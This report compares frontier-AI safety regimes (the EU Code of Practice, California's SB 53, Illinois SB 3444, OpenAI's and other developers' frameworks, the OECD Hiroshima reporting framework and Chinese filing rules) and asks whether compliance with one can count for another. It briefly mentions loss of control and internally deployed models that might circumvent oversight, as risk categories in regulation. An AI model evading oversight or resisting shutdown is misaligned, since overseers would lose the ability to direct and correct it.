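An agreement limited to conformity assessment bodies would bring Article 39 into use but would not cover frontier models. It would help their developers only if it expressly covered model evaluations. For example, the EU and the United States could agree that the AI Office would accept a CAISI evaluation of a model's cyber capabilities if CAISI used an agreed method and shared the full results. In return, CAISI could accept evaluations by the AI Office. The developer would avoid a second round of testing on that one risk but would still have to meet all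 the other obligations in Articles 53 and 55.

Negotiators would first need agreed testing methods, which do not exist yet. They would also need an American partner with something to offer in return, but CAISI cannot waive the state laws that contain most of the binding American duties.

A common technical standard might therefore be easier to achieve. European standards bodies often adopt international standards, and SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. If the EU adopted an international standard on evaluating frontier models as a harmonised standard, a developer that followed it would gain the presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covered. The developer could describe the same work in its California framework, without either government having to recognise the other's law.

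## Has any jurisdiction outside the EU accepted the EU Code of Practice as compliance?

No jurisdiction outside the EU appears to have accepted the EU Code of Practice as compliance with its own AI law. Two American proposals came closest. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept the Code. An Illinois bill six months later went further, since a developer that committed to the Code could have gained immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes.

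### OpenAI's letter to California

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), recommended that the state treat developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the EU Code of Practice) or when they enter into a safety agreement with a federal agency.

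Lehane's main reason was that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. He also argued that CAISI and the Code made possible testing that a state could not do, because such testing requires sensitive information and national security expertise. Finally, he expected Chinese companies to ignore state laws, so inconsistent rules would burden only their American competitors.

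The argument about China supports simpler or more uniform rules, but not the Code in particular. The argument about testing fits CAISI better than the Code, which leaves most testing to developers and the evaluators they hire. SB 53 did not require California to test models anyway. The case for accepting the Code therefore depends mostly on how much of California's law it duplicates.

Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. Recognition would not have exempted them, because a startup would still have had to sign the Code or negotiate a federal agreement to benefit.

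OpenAI (2025) published a post about the letter the next day with a slightly different emphasis, putting the federal agreement first and the Code second. The letter had urged California to align with standards that leading democracies were adopting, "including the US and EU", but the matching sentence in the post mentioned only the US government. The US government's dislike of the Code may explain the change.

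California adopted neither half of the request. SB 53 recognises only designated federal standards, and only for incident reporting. By August 2026, OpenAI instead wanted SB 53 expanded to cover models still in training, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The table compares OpenAI's request with California's law and the later Illinois bill.

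| | OpenAI's request | SB 53 as enacted | Illinois SB 3444 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside rules that count | The Code or a similar framework; an agreement with a federal agency | A designated federal law, regulation or guidance document | EU safety requirements; a federal testing agreement; another state's similar framework |
| What the developer must do | Sign | Meet the federal standard | Write a similar protocol and commit to the EU requirements or a federal agreement; or comply with the other state's framework |
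| What the developer is deemed to satisfy | State requirements in general | Incident reporting | The conditions for a liability shield |
| Who decides whether the rules are close enough | Not stated | Cal OES | The legislature for the EU and federal routes; probably a court for "substantially similar" |

### The Illinois bill and its liability shield

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. The bill set conditions under which a developer would not be liable for "critical harms", and imposed hardly any duties on developers. It defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

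To get this protection, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. A developer that met these conditions would still have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless.

Section 10(b) offered an alternative for a developer that had "produced" a protocol in a manner substantially similar to the bill's. That developer would be deemed to have met the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. Article 56 covers codes of practice, so these requirements were almost certainly those in the Code's safety and security chapter. xAI, which has signed only that chapter, could have used this route.

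The wording made the European route easier than the ordinary one. A developer using it had to produce a protocol, but section 10(b) did not require the developer to publish or follow it, and the developer did not need a transparency report. The developer also had to agree to be bound by the EU requirements, but there was no express condition that it meet them.

Suppose a developer signs the Code's safety chapter and writes a suitable protocol, but keeps the protocol private and skips some of the tests it promised. The model then helps someone make a nerve agent that seriously injures 120 people in Chicago. Under the ordinary route, the developer would have no immunity because it had neither published nor followed its protocol. Under the European route, it could argue that the bill treats both conditions as met. If that argument succeeded, the victims would have to prove that skipping the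 tests was reckless, which is harder than proving negligence.

The bill protected developers only from liability for the worst outcomes. If the same attack had injured 99 people and done little property damage, the shield would not have applied, and the victims could have sued under ordinary law.

Committing to the Code would have given a developer more legal protection in Illinois than in the EU, where following the Code is evidence of compliance but gives no immunity from civil claims. The EU has been extending liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault.

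The federal route was somewhat stricter. The agreement had to give a federal agency access to the developer's models, help it evaluate risks such as cyberattacks, and let the government release information about evaluations of models already available to the public. The developer also had to certify to the Illinois Attorney General that its agreement met these conditions, and a materially false certification would have violated the Act. The European route required no certification, so the state might not have learned that a developer was relying on the Code until someone sued.

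SB 3444 also contained a clause recognizing other states' frameworks, which none of the three enacted laws has. Under section 25(b), a developer that complied with another state's substantially similar framework would be deemed to comply with the Illinois Act. California's SB 53 would have been an obvious candidate, so a developer could have gained immunity in Illinois by obeying a law that gives no such immunity in California. This clause at least required actual compliance with the other state's framework.

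Under section 25(a), the whole Act, including its liability shield, would have stopped applying if the federal government had adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. The bill did not address harms that happened before the Act stopped applying, so victims and developers would probably have had to argue about those in court.

### Who supported the bill and what happened to it

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It backed SB 3261 instead, which combined catastrophic-risk reporting with child-safety rules.

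Two law professors told Munis that the bill asked too little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said liability for very dangerous activities does not usually depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in AI cases. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

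In mid-May 2026 OpenAI disavowed the shield. In written testimony that Transformer obtained, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company had supported the bill because it helped to harmonise frontier safety rules, and that some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence on liability for an endorsement.

That explanation has a problem, because the bill's harmonising provisions could do little without the shield. Developers had to publish a protocol only if they wanted immunity, so without the immunity they would have gained nothing from deemed compliance. OpenAI may well have cared most about getting the principle of recognition into a state law, but this bill was an odd choice for a first attempt.

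OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed SB 315, which Transformer traces to SB 3261. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The next day, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, after extending the deadline for committee action three times. The bill's official history, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), listed no further action by mid-June. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it.

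Cunningham does not seem to have fought hard for his bill. Cutinello's *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* reports that he chaired the subcommittee that had it. In May he led the package of bills that included SB 315, and by then he was looking to other states for a common standard. He told Capitol News Illinois that Illinois, California and New York would cover about 40% of the US AI market, according to CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. SB 315 became law with a federal route to compliance but no European one.

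### Could the Code replace California's law?

The liability shield was a separate idea from recognition, and a state could accept the Code without granting any immunity. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, objects even to that. The essay distinguishes harmonisation, in which governments align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but keep their own enforcement powers, from substitution, in which compliance with one framework replaces another. It argues that OpenAI's letter asked for substitution while calling it harmonisation. (The essay's quotations from the letter do not match the letter's actual text, but it describes the central request correctly.)

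The best support for this criticism is the word "sign". A company that signs the Code can later break its promise or leave. That matters less in the EU, because the AI Act still binds the company. If California treated the signature itself as compliance, the state would have nothing equivalent to fall back on.

A state could recognize the Code and still treat a failure to follow it as a violation of state law. SB 53 allows a form of substitution for federal standards, but makes failure to meet the federal standard a state violation. A clause on the Code could likewise deem a developer compliant only to the extent that it followed the Code.

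The California Attorney General would then have to decide whether a developer had followed the Code. Much of the evidence would be in documents the developer had sent to the AI Office in confidence. A California court might also interpret a passage of the Code differently from the AI Office, so the two could reach opposite conclusions on the same facts.

Another difficulty is that SB 53 requires publication, whereas under the Code companies send their full safety framework and model reports to the AI Office. The nomadsvagabonds essay calls public disclosure under the Code optional, but this is a slight understatement, because the safety chapter asks for published summaries where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and only to that extent. Californians could therefore learn less if the state accepted the Code as it stands.

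The following table shows how much of SB 53 a large developer would meet by following the Code's safety chapter in full.

| Duty under SB 53 | What the developer already has | What California would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A detailed framework covering most of the same ground | A full public version, with only permitted redactions |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | A model report with test results and mitigations | A public report with everything SB 53 lists |
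| Report critical safety incidents | A procedure that is often faster and asks for more detail | Reports to Cal OES, including on some harmless cases of deception |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Some of the underlying risk assessment | Regular summaries to Cal OES, including for models not offered in the EU |
| Protect whistleblowers | Some protection under EU law for staff there | Clear rights for employees in California |

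The Code and California's law define risk differently but cover many of the same risks. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three cover most of California's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that had assessed them properly for the AI Office would have little new analysis to do for California.

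Every model above California's computing threshold is also above the EU's, so the difference in thresholds is not a serious obstacle either. But SB 53 can cover a model that a developer uses only internally or never offers in Europe, even if the developer has no EU duties for it. A state that accepted the Code would need to require the developer to apply it to those models too.

California's SB 53 overlaps much more with the Code, which was written for frontier models, than with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, the privacy lawyer Haley Fine sees few similarities between SB 53 and the Act, but she mostly compares SB 53 with the high-risk rules. She makes some useful points, such as that the Act's definition of a serious incident includes environmental damage and violations of fundamental rights.

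Lehane was therefore largely right that the content is similar. But his proposal was flawed because similar safety work would not give California the public documents, incident reports or enforcement power that SB 53 provides.

The point about testing is also partly right. nomadsvagabonds accepts that California should not run its own tests involving classified biological threats, but points out that the state can require companies to publish safety protocols, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. California can do all this while CAISI tests the models, and the test results could inform the state's decisions if CAISI were free to share them.

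### What happens when the foreign rules change

A US state that accepted the Code would also have to decide which version to accept, because the EU could revise it. SB 3444 referred to requirements "adopted under Article 56" without giving a date.

State constitutions limit how far a legislature can delegate its power. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), the California Supreme Court said that a legislature may adopt another jurisdiction's existing rules, but that courts generally treat automatic adoption of its future rules as an unlawful delegation. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the same court interpreted a state land law that referred to a treaty with Japan. It read the law as adopting the treaty's terms as they stood when the law was enacted, so the later end of the treaty did not change them.

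The Illinois constitution has an express exception allowing state income-tax laws to follow federal tax law as it changes, but no similar exception for foreign safety codes. A lawyer challenging a reference to a changing code would cite that omission, though it does not prove that the reference is invalid.

If a court read SB 3444 as adopting the Code as it stood when the bill became law, the delegation problem would mostly disappear. But a developer could then have to commit to an old version to keep its immunity in Illinois, while the AI Office expected it to follow a newer one. If the court read the bill as including later changes to the Code, European drafters could alter the conditions for immunity in Illinois without any vote there.

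A supporter of the bill could answer that Illinois was giving a benefit to companies that had made a certain commitment, not adopting the Code as law. States similarly license doctors who graduate from accredited medical schools, even though the accreditors change their standards. This argument has some force, because courts have often accepted such arrangements when the outside body sets its standards for its own purposes, and the AI Office did not organise the Code to decide who can be sued in Illinois.

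The safer approach is for a state agency to designate a specific version by regulation and review each new one. SB 53 already gives Cal OES this role for federal standards, and the legislature could extend it to foreign standards. The agency would have to keep up with European changes, but a California official would still decide whether each new version was good enough.

Federal power over foreign relations sets another limit. The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for certain agreements with foreign governments. California could accept the Code without any agreement with the EU. Mutual recognition would be legally riskier because each side would have to promise something to the other.

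California has done something similar for carbon emissions. Under an agreement with Quebec, each government accepts the other's allowances in its carbon market. Before California could link the markets, its governor had to find that Quebec's requirements were equivalent to or stricter than California's. The first Trump administration sued over the agreement, and a federal district court rejected the challenge in 2020.

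That is encouraging for a state that wants to recognise foreign AI rules, but not conclusive. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with the president's foreign policy. If a president made opposition to the Code part of a formal policy towards the EU, the federal government could try the same argument against a state that accepted the Code. If the state only offered the Code as an option, it would have a fairly good reply, since no company would have to follow European rules.

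### Recognition in South Korea, Japan and the UK

South Korea is the most likely of these three countries to recognise the Code, because it has binding duties that the Code could help to meet. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The act's decree applies the strictest safety duties to models that reach 10^26 operations and meet other conditions. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for managing safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A Code signatory would already have done much of this work.

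Neither the act nor the decree appears to name the Code or let compliance with any foreign AI law count. The act has a recognition clause for "high-impact" AI, which is used in areas such as health care and hiring. An operator that has taken equivalent measures under other laws is deemed to have taken the measures the act requires. "Other laws" in a Korean statute most naturally means other Korean laws. The clause also does not cover the separate duties for the largest models. The ministry could accept Code documents as evidence, and its guidance on this could change more quickly than the decree.

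Japan's 2025 AI promotion law calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy, but it sets no penalties and no detailed safety duties for frontier developers that following the Code could satisfy. A company can tell the Japanese government that it follows the Code, and this may well help its reputation there, but the company would not be deemed to comply with any Japanese legal requirement as a result.

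The UK has no frontier AI law either. Its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary arrangements, so there is no British testing duty that signing the Code could satisfy. But the UK does accept EU rules for many physical products, such as toys and machinery, which manufacturers can sell in Great Britain if they meet EU requirements and carry the CE mark. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers continue this arrangement and decide whether to follow later changes to EU law. The act covers only tangible products, so ministers could not use it to recognise the Code for an AI model on its own. Parliament could take the same approach if it passed a frontier AI law.

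## How do developers use one document for several regimes?

A developer can write one document that meets two laws without a recognition clause in either. Several large American developers now do this to save work, though they divide their documents differently. OpenAI is the most explicit about which law each document is for.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May 2026, it kept its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that policy to specific legal duties, so readers need both to understand OpenAI's whole approach.

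OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a different legal role in each place. In California it is the frontier AI framework required by SB 53. In the EU it is only the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the AI Office receives in full. The same 20 pages are therefore the complete text for California and a summary for the EU. (Crowell & Moring describe the document as designed for all three state laws, but the only laws OpenAI names in it as examples are California's and the EU's.)

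OpenAI covers both laws in one document mainly by defining "systemic" risk to mean both catastrophic risk under SB 53 and systemic risk under the AI Act. This includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. These numbers come from California's SB 53, but OpenAI omits the serious injuries that the law also counts towards the 50. A poisoning that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 without meeting OpenAI's stated threshold. The omission probably has no legal effect, since OpenAI adopts the statutory meaning elsewhere in the document.

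The document covers the Code's four required risks, including harmful manipulation. In the entry on loss of control, OpenAI combined wording from the Code and SB 53. The entry starts with the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to the Code's definition, and ends with SB 53's wording on conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. For each of those, it estimates the severity and probability of harm and sets three tiers of model capability. For manipulation, it sets no tiers, calls its approach exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. By contrast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advises developers to define at least one tier beyond their current models' capabilities for every selected risk,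 including manipulation. This advice appears in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which it based mainly on the Code. The AI Office might therefore want more from OpenAI, although the full framework it receives may already contain more. California has little reason to object, because manipulation is not in itself part of its definition of catastrophic risk.

California is more likely to question how OpenAI treats internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a framework must also assess catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI writes that its process covers models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally deployed models that might circumvent oversight. That looks narrower than the statute requires. It might not cover an employee using an unreleased model to help design a biological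 weapon, because the model itself would not have circumvented oversight.

The table shows where OpenAI's document addresses some of the main requirements.

| Requirement | SB 53 | EU Code | Passage in OpenAI's framework | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework | Full text, with limited redactions | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Introduction: one document for both purposes | California on publication; EU on what the regulator receives |
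| Cover certain risks | Catastrophic risk | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Risk identification: the four named risks | EU |
| Report on each model | Public report at release | Report to the AI Office, with regular updates for the most capable models | Model reporting: one report with two legal names | California on publication; EU on updates |
| Report incidents | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | External reporting: "within the required deadlines" | Usually the EU |
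| Disclose changes to the framework | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Send updates to the AI Office within five business days | Update process: public changelog within 30 days | EU on speed; California on publication |
| Review the framework | Yearly | At least yearly | Framework assessment: at least every 12 months | Same |

One document can meet the yearly review requirement in both laws, but OpenAI still has to take separate steps for each regulator on most other points. Freshfields, a law firm, describes the EU system as more prescriptive and built around submissions to the regulator, and publishing a document in California does not count as submitting it to the EU regulator.

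OpenAI's passage on incident reports gives no number of days, so the company would not have to rewrite it if California shortened its deadline to 48 hours, as Newsom's plan proposes. But OpenAI would still have to file as many separate reports.

### Why a joint framework can increase legal risk

A developer that puts European commitments in its California framework may make them enforceable in California. According to Baker McKenzie, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework may be liable for up to $1 million per violation.

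Suppose a developer promised in a joint framework to report every serious incident within five days, to meet the Code's deadline for stolen model weights. If it reported an injury to Cal OES on day 10, it would have met California's statutory deadline but broken its own framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for breaking the framework. OpenAI avoids this problem by referring only to "the required deadlines".

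OpenAI also limits some of its promises to Europe. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that a model's risks may no longer be acceptable, it will reassess them and update its report on the model as appropriate, but only for models subject to the AI Act. Its promise to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its "most capable frontier models" is less clearly limited, since it doesn't mention the EU, although one of the exceptions cites the Code. SB 53 has no six-month rule, but California's Attorney General could argue that OpenAI has adopted one.

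OpenAI's exceptions to that promise are also wider than METR's. One of METR's exceptions applies only if a model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and available tools have all stayed the same. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not materially changed. If OpenAI gave an otherwise unchanged model access to customers' bank accounts, the six-month check might not lead to an update. The gap is fairly small, since OpenAI elsewhere lists riskier integrations as a possible reason to update a report.

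Developers can be held liable for breaking their promises, so they have a reason to word joint frameworks loosely. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the Code calls for independent evaluation, with some exceptions. Loose wording matters more in California than in the EU because the AI Office can hold OpenAI to the Code and to the full framework, while in California only the published text counts as the framework.

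### How other developers divide their documents

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared developers' policies with the Code. It listed one framework each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added a second framework for regulators, while the other three have revised or replaced theirs.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic first said the compliance framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage by AI or loss of control over it. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, probably for the EU, though it gives no reason.

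Keeping the two documents separate has a legal advantage, because Anthropic can promise more in its voluntary policy than the law requires without making those promises part of its California compliance framework. The disadvantage is that the documents cover different risks. The voluntary policy sets a threshold for models that can automate AI research, a risk Anthropic does not list for the framework. The framework's list includes cyberattacks, which are not among the voluntary policy's current thresholds.

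Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, does not state which law it is meant to satisfy. Google added a description of its internal governance, which SB 53 requires, but it could have had other reasons to do so. Google is more specific than OpenAI about manipulation, with an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It is vaguer about incidents, mentioning reporting only in passing and giving no deadline. Nothing in the framework says it is Google's only compliance document, so the company may well have others for regulators.

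Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is closer to California's SB 53 than to the Code, which Meta has not signed. In it, Meta makes two promises that resemble duties in SB 53. It will give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from internal use, as appropriate, and it will explain redactions in its model reports where it safely can.

Meta's framework currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It leaves out manipulation, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons, which SB 53 covers. The framework also covers only outcomes that are immediate or irreversible, so a slow campaign to distort public opinion would probably not qualify. Meta would have to fill that gap, or explain it, when showing the AI Office that it complies with the AI Act by other means.

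In December 2025 xAI (2025) declared that its framework "complies with" SB 53. By the following June, xAI (2026) was using terms from the Code's safety chapter. The declaration does not bind the California Attorney General, and using the Code's terms does not prove to the AI Office that xAI has followed the Code.

METR's template suggests a clearer way to merge documents. The August 2025 version relied mainly on the Code. In November METR added SB 53 as a source and marked each passage with the law it came from. One new section covers the reports on internal use that SB 53 requires. A developer could mark its own published framework the same way. This would help each regulator find the relevant promises, and might help the developer argue that a promise made for Europe was never meant for California. METR warns that its template may not fully comply with either law.

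### When one regulator uses what a developer told another

Any regulator can read a public framework and compare it with what the developer did. Confidential reports are harder to obtain, but they may be more useful as evidence.

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office on 3 March 2027 that on 1 March it discovered a theft of model weights that had already led to an injury. On 20 March it reports the theft to Cal OES, but says it discovered the theft on 8 March. The California report meets the state's 15-day deadline if the 8 March date is right, but is four days late if the developer knew on 1 March. The European report would be strong evidence against the developer.

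The AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office could pass to California, but the state's Attorney General could ask the developer for its own copy during a lawsuit. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court said that a foreign law forbidding disclosure does not by itself prevent an American court from ordering disclosure. The court hearing the lawsuit would still have to weigh the foreign government's interests.

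American courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. OpenAI's structure could complicate this, because OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU. The American company could argue that a report from the Irish company was not its own statement. That argument would be weaker if the American company had supplied the facts or approved the report.

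Getting information from California to Europe would also depend mostly on the developer. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among those Cal OES may send incident reports to, but the AI Act lets the Commission request information directly from the provider.

A report's facts are more useful to another regulator than its legal conclusions. For example, a developer that reports a harmless theft under the Code has not admitted that SB 53 required a report.

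Contradictory statements can also break the law themselves. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The ban is not limited to statements made to California. If a developer told the AI Office that a safeguard against bioweapons had failed its tests, then told the public that it had worked, the first statement could help prove that the second was misleading. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer would not be liable just because later tests proved it wrong.

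### The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a reporting format that developers can use across countries. It is based on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations developing advanced AI that came out of Japan's 2023 G7 presidency. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether organisations were following the code. The framework opened in February 2025 and received 25 reports in its first round.

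By 19 November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 more reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both years, and Cohere filed its first report in 2026. Amazon reported in 2025 and has not yet filed again. Mistral AI is not on the list, although OECD (2026) named it among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. No Chinese organisation is on the list either. The format is not specific to frontier AI, and other participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

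Version 2.0 of the OECD's reporting framework, launched on the same day as OpenAI's governance framework, has different questions for model developers and for companies that build applications or use AI. The OECD presents it as supporting "interoperability and consistency", but its disclaimer states that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". The OECD does not verify reports before publishing them and tells participants to leave out confidential information.

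No regulator appears to give Hiroshima reports legal weight. The three state laws recognise only federal standards, and the AI Act does not treat a Hiroshima report as proof of compliance. A developer could submit one to the AI Office as evidence, but it would be weak because nobody has checked it and it leaves out confidential test results.

Hiroshima reports also meet only some of regulators' needs, because the OECD invites organisations to update them once a year. A report could describe how a developer manages risk in general, but it could not replace a transparency report on a newly released model or an incident report due within 72 hours. Regulators could still agree to accept a Hiroshima report's answers for the general parts of a safety framework, such as internal governance, if the OECD matched its questions to their laws.

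For now, developers mostly reuse their existing practices when they report. Anthropic, for example, describes its safety practices once on its website and lists the voluntary pledges each one supports, including the Hiroshima code. A Hiroshima report is voluntary, but a misleading account of catastrophic risk in it could violate California's SB 53.

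## Does a Chinese filing count abroad, or foreign compliance in China?

No US or EU rule treats a Chinese filing as compliance, and China's rules on generative AI don't provide for accepting a foreign test, audit or certificate. Foreign companies can file in China, as Apple and Samsung did in 2026, but they must follow the Chinese procedure. Recognition would be hard to justify in either direction, because a Chinese filing mainly shows that a service won't give the public prohibited content, while the California and EU documents mainly deal with whether a model could help cause a disaster.

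### Algorithm filing and generative AI filing

Algorithm filing is the older of two procedures that people often confuse. It comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 and cover services such as news feeds, short videos and search rankings. The duty applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). In January 2023, rules on synthetic text, voices and images extended the duty to companies that supply the technology behind such services.

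The provider fills in an online form with the algorithm's type and purpose, a self-assessment and a description for the public. It has ten working days from launch to file, so the service may already be running. If the form is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number.

Generative AI filing comes before launch and involves testing the model. Its legal basis is a set of 2023 rules, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires providers of opinion-shaping services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. It contains no reference to a separate generative AI filing, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, created in practice around the security assessment. A public chatbot therefore normally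 needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing.

If an app calls a model that another company has already filed, the app's developer only has to register with the local internet regulator.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A video app's recommendation system | A company's own chatbot | An app that uses another company's filed model |
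| Timing | Within ten working days of launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Main evidence | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Safety assessment and officials' own tests | Proof of which filed model the app uses |
| Who decides | National or provincial regulator | Provincial regulator, then the CAC | Local regulator |

Local registration is the closest these rules come to a recognition clause. Alibaba's work to file its Qwen models counts in part for every app built on them. But local registration is open only to apps built on models filed in China, so an app that calls an unfiled American model can't use it.

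### How a provider files

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and use it only internally without having to file anything under the Measures. SB 53, by contrast, covers internal use too.

Whether a service can shape public opinion is a vague test, but regulators apply it broadly, and a general chatbot open to everyone would almost certainly meet it. The provider then goes through these steps:

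1. It assesses its training data, model and safety measures against the national standard, or hires an outside body to do so.
2. It applies to the internet regulator of its province or city. The file normally contains an application form, the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials also get access to the service.
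3. The provincial regulator checks the documents and puts its own questions to the model. It either asks for corrections or passes the file to the CAC.
4. The CAC reviews the file with other government departments and may test the model again. If satisfied, it issues a number and adds the service to a public list.
5. The provider launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number.

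The Interim Measures neither list the documents nor set a deadline for the review, which leaves regulators a lot of discretion. In February 2026, Beijing officials said one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Beijing had 325 filed services by late October (Qianlong, *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), about a quarter of the national total.

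A Chinese filing (*bei'an*, meaning "placing on record") works much like a licence, because a provider can't lawfully launch a covered service without one. News reports often call it an approval. It covers only the service described in the file. When Apple wanted to extend its AI features from phones to tablets and laptops, it had to add the new devices to its filing.

A filing also does not protect the provider from later action by regulators, who can demand explanations of the training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend the service. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 products by July.

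### The number of filings and the changes of 2026

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services and local regulators had registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the number of filed services grew by two-thirds in ten months. These totals are not counts of models or companies, since one company can file several services, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

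The 2023 measures are still called interim, but regulators extended the system to phone-based and companionship AI in 2026. On 15 July the CAC listed the first seven AI services that run on phones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). New rules on AI that imitates human companionship also took effect that month. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that they require safety management from deployment until the service ends, and bar providers from passing users' conversations to third parties. The first filed companionship service appeared in the CAC's list for September and October.

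A general AI law could change much more. China's planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on one. Until such a law passes, the filing system is based on rules written for services offered to the public.

### What the national standard tests

The assessment follows GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), in May 2026. The "T" means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration. A provider that ignored it would struggle to satisfy the regulator. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped to draft it.

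The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

| Group | Types | Examples | Minimum test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health | 50 |
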